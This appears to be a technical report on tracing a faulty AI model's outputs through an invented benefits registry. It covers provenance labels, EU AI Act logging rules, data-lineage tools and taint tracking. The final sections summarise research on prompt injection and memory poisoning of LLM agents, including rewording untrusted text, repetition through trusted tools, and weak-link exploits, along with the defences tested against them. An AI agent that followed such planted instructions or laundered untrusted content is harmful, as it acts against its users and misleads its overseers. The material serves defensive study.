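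UniProt labels individual statements as well as whole records. The labels are codes from a shared list of evidence types, with different codes for, say, an experiment that a curator read about and an automatic prediction. According to the database's 2018 paper, *UniProt*, every automatic annotation has a label for its evidence or source.

Recording the source matters because one change can affect a very large number of records. Bateman and colleagues report that an update to one automatic system created 9,141 rules, which immediately produced 119,579,654 predictions, or about 13,000 per rule. If one rule proved faulty, a label naming it would make it possible to look up its predictions directly instead of searching more than 100 million. UniProt's 2023 paper, again called *UniProt*, describes how, at each release, UniProt checks every unreviewed record against every rule in its main rule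 system and adds or updates annotations accordingly.

Google's ProtNLM, a language model, has also written names into the database. It reads a protein's sequence and produces a description in English. By the fourth release of 2024, it had named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had previously listed as "uncharacterized", or about one in nine of all records. One part of the system learned from the names of millions of proteins already in UniProt, according to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*. These names have no curated rule behind them to inspect, so the label has to identify the model and its version for anyone to find the names that a particular version produced.

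Machine-predicted functions can be wrong in ways that a label does not reveal. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 predictions for proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The predictions were EC numbers, four-part codes for the reaction an enzyme speeds up. Another team had made them with a different model, DeepECTransformer, so the results do not measure ProtNLM's accuracy.

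Of the 453 predictions, 136 were correct but not new, because UniProt already listed the same function. Another 27 were less precise than the existing entry. People examined the remaining 290 individually, comparing them with published research and other databases. They rejected a prediction if, for example, *E. coli* was known not to have the predicted function, or if experiments showed that another protein performed it and had no backup. The researchers concluded that current methods mostly fail to make new predictions and make basic logical errors that human annotators avoid.

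Versioning helped with part of this work. In 121 cases, the EC number in UniProt's August 2024 entry exactly matched the prediction. For 87 percent of these, the number was already in the UniProt version the model's developers had used to build the training data, so the model had probably repeated something it had learned. Without a record of which version the developers used, those matches could have looked like independent confirmation.

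Software developers label AI-written code more loosely. Git, the most widely used version-control system, stores each set of changes as a commit with an author, a date and a message. Some coding assistants add a line to the message that names the tool as a co-author. Git links commits by hash, much like the chain described above, so altering an old commit changes the identifiers of all the later ones and is hard to do unnoticed. But the author's name and the co-author line are ordinary text that anyone can type or leave out, so the label is easy to get wrong. The label also covers a whole commit, so if a developer rewrites half of the assistant's code before committing it, the message does not show which half.

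For images, video and audio, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, developed the C2PA standard. It attaches a signed statement of how the file was made or edited, along with a hash that ties the statement to the content. The statement is usually stored in the file as metadata. A platform may drop it when compressing an upload, and a screenshot doesn't include it. A missing statement is therefore poor evidence that a person made the file.

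The same thing could happen to the registry's labels. If a label is a sentence at the end of a case summary, the next system may cut it off or paraphrase it. A required database column is harder to lose, though someone could still export the data without it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk, but those duties do not apply yet. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, although the Act exempts some that perform only preparatory tasks. The flagging model's status would depend on how the agency uses it.

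Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, throughout the system's lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*).

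These duties were to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The table lists the new dates, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the dates for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

| Duty and system | Date |
|---|---|
| Logging: stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for benefits eligibility | 2 December 2027 |
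| Logging: high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Logging: high-risk systems for public authorities that were in service before the duties applied | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Marking: generative systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking: older generative systems | 2 December 2026 |

If the invented registry were in the EU and its models were already in service, the agency could have until August 2030 to comply with the logging rules. Even then, the agency would still decide much of what the label contains. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act does not expressly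 require a model version, a run identifier or a hash. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging inputs and identifying datasets and runs to meet Article 12, but it is guidance for engineers, not part of the Act.

The six-month minimum could also be too short. Suppose the agency discovered the fault on day 240. A deployer that kept logs for exactly six months would have deleted any from before about day 57, including the log of the flag on record 48,213. The law requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, and a benefits agency has good reason to keep logs for at least as long as claimants can appeal. Data protection law may, however, limit how long it can keep personal details.

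The marking duty in Article 50(2) already applies. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way as artificially generated or manipulated. Such a mark would help the registry separate machine-written text from a clerk's notes. But it does not have to identify the model, so an overseer could not use it alone to find the output of one faulty version.

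Technical standards might eventually fill these gaps. The May 2026 version of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft expired on 19 November. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a log format with a SHA-256 chain and required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. That draft remains valid until February 2027 and cites the AI Act's logging rules. Both are working documents, so operators of a registry that adopts either should expect the format to change.

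In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, the sample record of an action includes the agent, the person it acted for, the service it called and the permissions it had. A trace identifier links the record to others from the same task, and a parent identifier links it to the event that prompted it. An auditor could use these records to establish who asked for the address check on day 12 and whether the model was allowed to write the flag, but these are also different questions from the overseer's. The payment decision on day 31 belongs to a separate task with its own trace identifier, so the two tasks would remain unconnected unless the payments system also listed what it read. The sample also has no field for the model's version or the hash of its inputs, so the registry would have to add both.

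## Following records through databases, pipelines and exports

The label on the flag for record 48,213 identifies what produced the flag, but not where it went. To trace where it went, an overseer needs lineage, a record of the links between datasets. Many companies already run software that collects these links, mainly to predict what will break if someone changes a table or to find the source of an error in a report. These uses need less detail than tracing a faulty model's output.

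### How lineage tools find links

One way to trace data is to have each job, meaning a program or query that processes data, report what it read and wrote. OpenLineage is an open standard for these reports, which it calls events. A collecting system builds a graph from the events of many jobs, as OpenLineage's *Object Model* explains. If one job writes a table and another reads it, the table connects them in the graph. Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) describes how Presto, a query engine, sends these events to collecting systems such as Marquez and DataHub.

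A second method is to parse SQL, the language that most databases use for queries. A parser reads the text of a query, without running it, and works out which columns the result depends on. It often needs the table definitions too. If a query joins two tables and selects `name`, for example, the definitions show which table has that column. DataHub's *SQL Lineage* says that DataHub's parser looks up these definitions in its own catalogue, and that most open-source parsers cannot look them up.

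The queries can come from a database's log of everything it ran, so after a fault an overseer may be able to reconstruct links that nobody planned to collect. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) presents a tool for engineers who have the log but no access to the database. Both the log and the import have to go back far enough. DataHub imports only the last full day of queries by default, so the benefits agency would have to set an earlier start date to cover its 90 days.

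When one service calls another, it can pass on a trace identifier, like the one in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, and both services write it in their logs. OpenLineage has a similar feature for jobs, in which a run's record identifies the parent run that started it. OpenLineage's *1.52.0* (July 2026) put the parent's details into one block of settings that tools can pass on. But such identifiers cannot connect the day 20 summary to the day 31 payment decision, because the two systems never called each other.

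### One nightly job as an OpenLineage event

Suppose that the invented payments system runs this query on the night of day 31:

```sql
INSERT INTO suspensions
SELECT c.claimant, c.benefit
FROM claims c
JOIN case_summaries s ON c.claimant = s.claimant
WHERE c.payment_day = 31
  AND s.text LIKE '%address unconfirmed%'
```

The query takes the 5,000 claims due for payment that day and looks up each claimant's case summary. If the summary contains the words "address unconfirmed", the query adds the claim to the list of suspensions.

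The job would send an event when it starts and another when it finishes. The table shows the main fields, which follow the format in OpenLineage's *Example Lineage Events*. The table lists both inputs and outputs in the second event, although a job can also list its inputs in the first.

| Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventType` | COMPLETE | The run finished |
| `eventTime` | Day 31, 02:14 | When it finished |
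| `run.runId` | 5b20… | Identifies this night's run and matches the START event |
| `job.namespace` | payments_agency | The group of jobs that this job belongs to |
| `job.name` | suspend_payments | The job's name, which is the same every night |
| `inputs` | registry.claims, registry.case_summaries | The tables it read |
| `outputs` | payments.suspensions | The table it wrote |
| `producer` | A web address | The software that created the event |

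The event contains no claimant number. It links the whole table of summaries to the whole table of suspensions, so tracing forward from one flag would return every suspension the job has ever made.

Optional blocks called facets add detail. One stores the text of the query and another the version of each table, if the database numbers its versions. A third lists links between columns, and OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* divides these into two types. A link is direct if the output value comes from the input value, and indirect if the input only affects which values appear, for example through a filter or a join. The nightly query produces these links:

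| Input column | Type of link | Role in the query |
|---|---|---|
| `claims.claimant` | Direct and indirect | Copied to the output, and used to match the tables |
| `claims.benefit` | Direct | Copied to the output |
| `claims.payment_day` | Indirect | Filter |
| `case_summaries.claimant` | Indirect | Used to match the tables |
| `case_summaries.text` | Indirect | Filter |

The faulty flag reached the suspension indirectly, through the text of the summary. The query copies none of that text, so a tool that keeps only direct links would miss the connection, just as where-provenance missed the address flags. According to DataHub, its parser ignores columns that appear only in filters and joins, so its column lineage for this job would not link the summaries to the suspensions, although its table lineage would.

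A job can also describe which part of a table it read. OpenLineage's *Subset Definition Facets* allow conditions such as `payment_day = 31`, which would narrow the event from all claims to the 5,000 due that day. If the model raised its flags evenly across people and days, only three or four of those 5,000 claimants would have had a flag by then, and the event still would not show which ones.

If the agency kept the text of a fixed query and the tables as they stood on day 31, it could find out by running the query on those tables again, so both are worth storing. Rerunning the query is not enough for a program that fetches records and applies its rules in code, because it would reproduce only part of the decision.

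Jobs that write several tables can produce false links, because a collecting system by default links every input of a job to every output. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, gives the example of a job that copies table A to table C and table B to table D. The system records four links, two of them false. If the agency ran payments and renewals as one job, a trace from a benefits summary could reach licence decisions that never used the summary.

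OpenLineage's *1.53.0* (2026), released on 1 September, added facets that remove false links between tables. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* explains that a job can now list the exact sources of each output, and that collecting systems should then stop inferring any others. These sources are still tables, columns or other jobs, so the facets don't identify individual rows.

### What current tools record

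The table compares OpenLineage and DataHub with Unity Catalog, the data catalogue from the software company Databricks. The OpenLineage row also describes the detail Marquez can get, because Marquez depends on the events it receives.

| Tool | Smallest unit | Reads that lead to no write | Period covered | Some stated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLineage | Column, or a subset of a table that a condition describes | Yes, if the job sends an event | Depends on the collecting system | False links from jobs with several outputs, unless they use the new facets |
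| DataHub | Column | As usage statistics from query logs | Last full day of queries by default | Columns in filters and joins, scripts with several statements |
| Databricks Unity Catalog | Column | Yes | Since September 2024 in the catalogue, 395 days in the tables for searching | Renamed tables, the contents of custom functions |

How a lineage tool records reads matters because a decision system may read a record, make a decision, and send the result somewhere the tool does not cover. Databricks' *Lineage system tables reference* shows that Unity Catalog records such a read with the table, the column, the time and, where it can, the user and the job. That record is good evidence that the payments system had access to the summaries on day 31. But it has no field for the row, and Databricks warns that its lineage tables contain only a subset of all reads and writes.

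One of the gaps affects the first link. Unity Catalog's column lineage leaves out values that a program inserts directly instead of copying from another column. If the flagging model writes "address mismatch" into a column, the column lineage doesn't record that write, so the agency would have to start from the label that the registry required on entry.

A trace could also lead to a record that was never saved. Databricks' *Lineage in Unity Catalog* notes that lineage events remain even if the database cancels the transaction that produced them.

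All these tools can show that a job read a table, and often which columns it used. Their main limitation for an overseer is that they can't show which rows a particular decision used. An engineer can rename a column without that information, but the agency needs it to find which of 300,000 decisions used one of 2,000 flags.

### Row lineage and change feeds

Apache Iceberg, an open format for large tables that several query engines can share, has a feature called row lineage. According to the *Iceberg Table Spec*, version 3 of the format requires engines to maintain two values for each new row. `_row_id` is a number that identifies the row within its table, and `_last_updated_sequence_number` identifies the commit, or saved set of changes, that last altered the row.

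In the invented registry, with one commit to each table per day, two of the rows for claimant 48,213 might look like this:

| Table | Content | `_row_id` | `_last_updated_sequence_number` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Address mismatch | 1,204 | 12 |
| Case summaries | Summary that mentions the address | 877 | 20 |

If someone corrected the flag's wording on day 26, a database engine that treats the correction as an update would keep the row number, 1,204, and change the recorded day from 12 to 26. The agency could then see that this was the same row the summary model had read and that its content had changed since.

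But nothing in row 877 refers to row 1,204. Iceberg numbers the rows of each table separately, so the summaries table may have its own row 1,204, about a different person. Row lineage follows a row over time within one table, but does not record which rows in other tables came from that row.

A row can lose its identity even within one table. Some engines update a row by deleting whatever matches a value and adding a replacement, without reading the old row first, so Iceberg treats the replacement as a new row. It also treats rows written by `INSERT OVERWRITE`, a command that replaces existing data, as new. The Iceberg developer rdblue explained during the design that engines cannot detect whether the user meant to keep the old rows. When an older table is upgraded to version 3, AWS notes that both row-tracking values are empty until the first write, and the specification adds that snapshots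 from before the upgrade never receive row numbers.

A change feed lists the rows inserted, updated or deleted between two versions of a table. For the flags table, it would show that the flag appeared on day 12 and, if the clerk removed it, disappeared on day 26. The agency could use the feed to establish which flags existed on a given night, but not who had read them, because reading a row does not change it.

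Change feeds also expire. Databricks says that its feed is not meant as a permanent record and recommends that organisations needing the full history copy the changes to another table. A query of the feed fails if a column was renamed during the period it covers. For tables in Delta Lake, the other format that Databricks supports, the feed does not provide row numbers, so the agency would have to match changes to people by claimant number.

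### Logging what each decision read

To trace individual decisions, the agency has to add something that these tools do not produce: a read set for each decision. A read set is a list of every record or field that the decision consulted, in the version that it consulted. Iceberg's two numbers are convenient for this, because together with the table's name they identify one version of one row. The read set for the suspension of claimant 48,213 could be as short as this:

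suspension of day 31 ← claims, row 5,310, commit 9; case summaries, row 877, commit 20

The summarising run needs a read set too:

summary of day 20 ← flags, row 1,204, commit 12; bank details, row 96, commit 3

A forward trace then only requires searching the read sets. A search for row 1,204 of the flags table finds the summary, and a search for row 877 of the summaries table finds the suspension.

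The version number covers the whole row, so it would also change if someone updated a telephone number in that row. Each field that a model writes therefore still needs its own version identifier.

The read set should also include searches that found nothing, such as the renewals system's check that a person has no flag. If the model had failed to raise a flag when it should have, or had raised it on the wrong person's record, the empty result would be the only link between the fault and the renewal.

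Neither the registry nor the payments system can easily produce a complete read set alone. The registry can log which rows it returned, but not which decision they were for. The payments system can identify the decision but may not have the version of each row. If the payments system sends a decision number with every request, the registry can log that number with the row versions.

This is not enough if the payments system fetches claims in batches or works from a local copy. In either case, the system itself has to record which rows it used for each claimant.

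The agency could send read sets as OpenLineage events by treating each decision as a separate run, with a subset condition that names the claimant. The standard permits jobs this small, but the agency would have to write the code that produces the events. With read sets, the agency can go from a link between two tables to a list of decisions the model may have influenced, which it needs before it can test anything.

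### Where links break

Data often leaves the systems that a lineage tool covers. Some breaks leave signs that an overseer can look for.

| Break | Invented example | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| File export | A clerk downloads the summaries as a spreadsheet, and another office uploads it | A read with no write, and later a write with no source |
| Outside interface | A housing association requests records through the registry's interface and stores them | Regular requests from an account that reports no jobs |
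| Opaque script | A stored procedure copies phrases from the summaries into letters | A job with missing inputs or outputs |
| Renaming | An engineer renames the summaries table | One table's history ends when another's begins |
| Retyping | A caseworker reads a summary on screen and types "address unconfirmed" into another system | Usually none |

Unity Catalog's records make the first sign fairly easy to search for. A read-only event has an empty target and a write-only event has an empty source, so the agency can list the tables that received data with no recorded source. It would then have to ask the people who run those tables where the data came from. Retyping is harder to trace because the new entry looks like ordinary human work. An overseer could search for similar wording, but would miss entries in which a caseworker paraphrased the summary.

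A stored procedure is a program that a database keeps and runs by name. A query that calls one doesn't have to mention the columns the procedure uses, so a parser may be unable to identify them from the query. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) suggests either inserting the procedure's code into the query before parsing it or recording the procedure's column links by hand. Similarly, when a query uses a custom function, Unity Catalog records that use but not which tables the function read.

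Two tools can also record the same table under different names. Apache Hop's *OpenLineage dataset identity*, part of the manual for a data-integration program, warns that events from different tools connect only if they identify the table in the same way. Otherwise the graph shows two separate tables, with the tool that writes the data linked to one and the tool that reads it linked to the other. Changing the naming rules similarly breaks links to older events.

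Missing permissions can also look like a break in the lineage. In Unity Catalog, a user without access to a downstream table sees a masked item and cannot trace records past it. Whoever oversees a model therefore needs permission to view lineage in every department that might use its output, and should arrange this before a fault occurs.

Lineage software sometimes fails. OpenLineage's *1.51.0* (July 2026) fixed a bug in its connection to Spark, a widely used data-processing engine. When a program added rows to a table in one common way, the lineage event listed no output. An earlier fault, described in NewReleases' *github OpenLineage/OpenLineage 1.47.0*, was more serious because a badly formed storage address caused the software to drop all lineage events without a warning. The receiving system can lose links too. According to Google Cloud's *OpenLineage mapping*, the company's catalogue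 imports column links only if the event includes the field for the type of transformation.

Some of these failures are easy to check for. OpenLineage's *Python Client* requires each run to send one START event and one event that marks its completion, cancellation or failure. A START without an ending means the job crashed or an event went missing. This check would not catch the Spark bug, because both events could arrive without listing an output. The agency should therefore also look for finished jobs that normally write a table but list none. If the software drops every event from a job, only an independent record, such as the job schedule, will show that the job ran.

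### How losses add up

Small losses at each hop compound over a chain. If a tool captures a fraction *p* of the links at each hop, and the losses are independent, it captures a complete chain of *n* hops with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95 percent per hop, three hops give 0.95³, or about 86 percent. If 300 affected decisions were each three hops from a flag, a trace would find about 257 of them and miss about 43. To find 95 percent of the decisions, the agency would need to capture about 98.3 percent of the links at each hop.

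| Links captured per hop | One hop | Three hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Real losses are rarely independent. The Spark bug removed the output of every job that wrote in the affected way, so a trace through any of those jobs would stop there, however good the other links were. The average can therefore look acceptable even when all of one office's decisions are missing.

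A trace is more likely to find a decision if more than one route leads to it. If the payments system read both the flag and the summary, the trace could reach the suspension directly or in two hops. With a 95 percent chance of following each hop, it would miss both routes only about 0.5 percent of the time. But about 9 percent of the time, it would find the direct route and miss the one through the summary. The agency would then know about the suspension but might test it by removing only the flag, and so overlook the summary's effect.

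Little published evidence exists on the capture rate in practice. DataHub reports 97 to 99 percent accuracy for its SQL parser in its own benchmarks, which would give 91 to 97 percent over three hops. Its article on the parser describes a comparison, using about 7,000 queries that select data and 2,000 that create tables, that measured the share of queries for which a parser produced any lineage at all. Separate tests checked whether the lineage was correct. DataHub acknowledges that its parser had the table definitions and its competitors did not. The parser also leaves out filters and joins by design, so even a perfect score would not mean that it had found the link between the summaries and the suspensions.

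Zhang and colleagues do count filters and joins, but they demonstrate their tool on examples and give no accuracy rate. In one example, with three queries from an online shop, the existing parser SQLLineage wrongly assigned four columns to one table and missed four that another table had received from it. They also asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which columns a change would affect. It found every column that received the changed data directly but missed those affected only through conditions such as joins.

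The agency would do better to measure its own rate. It could create test claimants in a copy of the system, flag each one, and run the nightly jobs. Because it would know which summaries and suspensions the flags should reach, it could count how many the trace found at each hop. Repeating the test after every software update would also catch a bug like the one in Spark before it hid months of decisions.

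## Following influence through other AI models

Read sets can link a suspension to a case summary, and the summary to a flag. But the read set for the day 20 summary of record 48,213 lists a flag and some bank details without showing which of them influenced the summary. The summary's wording may not show this either, because a language model rewrites its inputs.

### Labelling everything the model read

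The cautious solution is to assume that every input mattered. A taint label is a mark that travels with data and passes to whatever software computes from it. Security engineers use such labels to follow untrusted data through a program. For a language model, the cautious rule gives each output the labels of all its inputs:

*L*(output) = *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ …

This rule misses influence only if the record of inputs is incomplete or if the influence came through the model's training. Its weakness is that labels accumulate. Suppose the invented summary model processes 50 randomly chosen people in each prompt to save money. Only 0.2 percent of people have a flag, but the chance that a prompt includes at least one flagged person is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If the model summarises all 1,000,000 records this way, about 95,000 summaries carry a flag's label, although only 2,000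 are about flagged people. If it later rewrites every summary in new random groups of 50, with the old summaries as inputs, the share of summaries carrying a label rises to 1 − 0.998²⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent.

Security researchers call this label creep. The agency could prevent most of it by giving each person a separate prompt, which would keep the number of labelled summaries near 2,000. That isn't possible for an agent that has to combine many records in one task.

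When software uses the labels to block actions, creep can make it block legitimate ones. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested 13 legitimate actions, such as bank transfers, for which an agent's context (the text it was working from) included both trusted and untrusted text. A rule that refused any sensitive action with untrusted text in the context blocked all 13. A finer rule checked the source of each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a transfer, and replaced a doubtful value if a trusted source supplied another. It allowed nine of the actions and still rejected every value an attacker had supplied.

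More excess labels are acceptable when an overseer is only making a list for review than when software uses the labels to block payments. Still, a list of nearly everyone is no help. Passing on only the labels of inputs that probably influenced the output shortens the list, but each wrong estimate of influence can leave a wronged claimant off it.

### Three paths through an agent

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) present NeuroTaint in *Ghost in the Agent*. The program estimates influence from an agent's logs after the agent has finished. They designed it to investigate attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email. A source is a tool whose results may contain the attacker's text, and a sink is a tool whose use has consequences, such as one that sends email. In the registry, the flag would be the source and the suspension would be the sink.

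NeuroTaint looks for three kinds of path between them.

| Path | Example from Cai and colleagues | Invented registry |
|---|---|---|
| Content carried through rewording | A web page tells an agent to put a patient's details into a memo in its own words | "Address mismatch" becomes "address unconfirmed" in a summary |
| Influence on a choice without copied content | A search result makes an agent send its work to an outside address | A model reads the flag and puts the case in a slower queue without mentioning the address |
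| Delayed reuse through memory | An agent stores a confidential forecast and uses it in a report three days later | The payments system reads a summary 11 days after the model wrote it |

To track delayed reuse, NeuroTaint stores the taint label with the text when an agent saves it to memory, and restores the label when the agent retrieves the text. The label identifies the source event and its time. NeuroTaint checks whether the source contributed to the agent's use of a sink only when that use occurs, so restoring a label does not trigger an alert.

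It begins with cheap comparisons between the source and what the agent sent to the sink:

- **Marker:** NeuroTaint appends a unique code to the source text and looks for it in the sink.
- **Shared wording:** It finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
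- **Similar meaning:** A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and NeuroTaint compares the lists. The usual threshold is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is the closest match, rising to 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
- **Similar passages:** It repeats the comparison of meaning on short pieces of the source, because one relevant sentence can get lost in a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's choice. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has another language model judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

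Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real path from source to sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real paths and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real paths found, was 0.928. FIDES, a security system that mainly looks for a route between tools without examining the content, found 108 paths, raised 106 false alarms and scored 0.522. On the harder kinds of path, NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 influenced choices and 28 of 30 cases of reuse across sessions or agents.

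NeuroTaint did worse when an agent had reworded the content several times. It missed seven of these 42 scenarios, and those seven were more than half of its 13 misses. In each, the meaning had drifted so far from the source that the similarity fell below the threshold.

The false alarms are more worrying for a registry. In all 14 scenarios where the agent's output was on the same topic as the source but did not come from it, NeuroTaint wrongly reported a path. Comparing meanings cannot distinguish a summary that repeats the model's flag from one that mentions an unconfirmed address because a letter came back undelivered.

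NeuroTaint raised only one false alarm in the 180 scenarios with neither a shared topic nor an output the model could have produced from general knowledge. But if the agency checked all 300,000 decisions and 300 of them really had a path from a flag, NeuroTaint would find about 280 of those and, even at that low rate, raise about 1,700 false alarms. The agency should therefore use its read sets first and run such a test only on decisions with a recorded route from a flag.

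The results also depend on the agent. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly weak model. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of paths found fell from 93.5 to 54.7 percent. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger model stopping some attacks before they reached a sink, which left no completed path to find. The 93.5 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how NeuroTaint will perform with other agents, though the drop does not show that it became worse at tracing.

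### Removing parts of the context

NeuroTaint's last test is a form of context attribution, which estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed by removing it and checking what changes. Let *S* be all the parts of the prompt and *v*(*S*) the probability that the summary mentions an address problem. The effect of part *i* is

*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*).

Suppose the summary mentions the problem 90 percent of the time with the flag in the prompt and 60 percent of the time without it. The flag's effect is 30 percentage points. But if the agency reruns the model only once without the flag, there is a 60 percent chance that the summary will still mention the problem, and the agency may conclude that the flag had no effect. To estimate the difference, the agency has to run the model many times both with and without the flag.

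As with any counterfactual replay, the agency has to remove the flag together with everything derived from it, such as an older summary that repeats it. NeuroTaint removes one source at a time, so it could miss the combined effect of the flag and the older summary. The agency can leave an undelivered letter in the same prompt because the letter is independent of the flag. If the new summary still mentions the problem just as often because of the letter, the flag made no difference.

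If the agency knows the lineage of each part of a prompt, it can compare the full prompt with one version that leaves out every part descended from the faulty model. Without the lineage, it could test every combination of parts, but a prompt with 20 parts has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

The text that replaces a removed flag can also affect the summary. If the agency replaces the flag with "No relevant information found", the summary model could write as if someone had checked the address and found nothing wrong. Leaving the field out might produce a different summary. The agency should use whatever the record would have contained if the flagging model had never written to it.

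Another weakness of NeuroTaint's test is that the judge predicts what the agent would have done, without rerunning it. The judge also gives a confidence score, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability. An agency that has stored its prompts and can still run the model does not need to rely on such a prediction.

### Weighting the links

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, records influence at the time an agent writes to its memory, so it doesn't have to be reconstructed later. Each memory entry has a digital signature and a place in an append-only log. Each entry also lists its parents, the earlier entries that were in the agent's context when it was written, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each.

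The weights can be set in three ways. The simplest gives every parent a weight of 1, which amounts to labelling everything the model read. The second uses another language model to score how much each parent influenced the new entry. The third uses attention, the values inside a model that govern how much it draws on each part of its input. This method works only for organisations that can inspect the model's internals. Ouyang and Hou report results for the first two.

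MemLineage also gives each entry a trust level from 0, for trusted, to 3, for material from outside. A link is strong if its weight *w* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The new entry *c* takes the worst level among the parents *p* to which it has a strong link:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

The label crosses only strong links, and it keeps its full strength when it does, so an untrusted label always reaches the end of a chain of strong links. MemLineage treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted.

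Long chains can break this rule. In one of Ouyang and Hou's examples, an agent repeatedly writes new entries based on its previous ones, and the judge becomes less confident at each step. The weight of the link at step *K* is

*w*_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(*K*−1).

| Step *K* | Weight | Strong if *τ* = 0.10 | Strong if *τ* = 0.30 | Strong if *τ* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
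| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

A threshold of 0.50 keeps the label for two steps but loses it at the third. A threshold of 0.30 loses it at the fifth, where the entry becomes trusted again. To keep the label for all five steps, the threshold has to be below the fifth weight, about 0.216. Ouyang and Hou give 0.10 as the ceiling because it is the highest value they tested that works. The next higher value they tested was 0.30, but 0.20 would also work because it is below 0.216.

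The falling weights are an assumption in the software, not measurements of a real judge. Each weight describes only the link between two neighbouring entries, so there is no strong reason to expect weights to fall along the chain. A summary of a summary can depend entirely on the one before it, and then every link would deserve a weight near 1. Still, the example shows that a threshold chosen by testing one step can fail on a longer chain. Lowering the threshold keeps more labels but brings back label creep.

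Weak links can also add up. Suppose a summary draws on five notes that all repeat the same false flag, and the judge gives each a weight of 0.20. With a threshold of 0.30, none of the notes passes its label on to the summary, even though the summary might be completely different without them. An attacker can exploit this weakness. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, an untrusted parent with a weight of 0.20 fell below the 0.30 threshold because trusted parents had the strong links.

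MemLineage stopped all three kinds of scripted attack in the main test, while signatures alone stopped one. In a test with GPT-5.3-Codex, an agent without protection took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials, and an agent with MemLineage never took it. The scripted attacks ran with every link set to 1, so those results are good evidence for recording everything an agent read, but they do not show that a judge can safely decide which inputs to ignore.

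The benefits agency needs the opposite of MemLineage's default. If the evidence about a summary's parents is weak or missing, the summary should stay on the list of possibly affected records. Ouyang and Hou describe a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on memories without recorded parents. This setting blocked one of their four legitimate test tasks. If an agency were only compiling a list, the same caution would lead to an extra review rather than a blocked payment.

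### Binding authority to origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that this kind of lineage fails because an attacker can change the evidence it depends on. An agent can reword an untrusted web page as its own note, which then looks harmless and has no link to the page. A trusted tool can repeat untrusted text, which then appears to come from the tool. An attacker can plant the same claim in several places so that it appears to have independent support.

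In tests with eight language models, these methods made an unprotected agent carry out the attacker's action 68 percent of the time. A lineage system reduced this to 47 percent. It stopped the planted agreement but often failed against rewording and repetition by trusted tools.

Louck also tried a stricter system, which refused to act unless it had a conclusive link to a trusted source. The success rate of attacks through rewording fell from 78 percent to zero, but attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74 percent of the time. The system also refused every legitimate action whose provenance was inconclusive.

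Louck's alternative bases a text's authority on its origin. When something enters memory, software outside the model records which channel it came through, whatever source the text names. Anything derived from it inherits the least trusted origin among its inputs, and rewording cannot improve that origin. Text from users or trusted tools can cause a consequential action, the agent's own notes can only inform one, and text from outside has no authority to cause one. An agent can act on an untrusted value only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or a user approves that exact action. In the same tests, no attack succeeded, and the agent could still carry out all the legitimate actions that had confirmation.

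The argument is weaker against lineage recorded by outside software than against lineage inferred from the text. Louck's lineage system was a reconstruction of the general approach, and rewording removed the link to the source in the tests. If a gateway stores the full prompt, as the invented registry should, rewording the flag doesn't remove the record that the summary model read it. The argument applies more to similarity tests, such as NeuroTaint's, and to judges that decide which links count.

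Inheriting the least trusted origin is another form of labelling everything the model read. The labels can still spread widely, but they limit only what an agent may do without confirmation, so many summaries can carry a low-trust label and still be useful for ordinary work.

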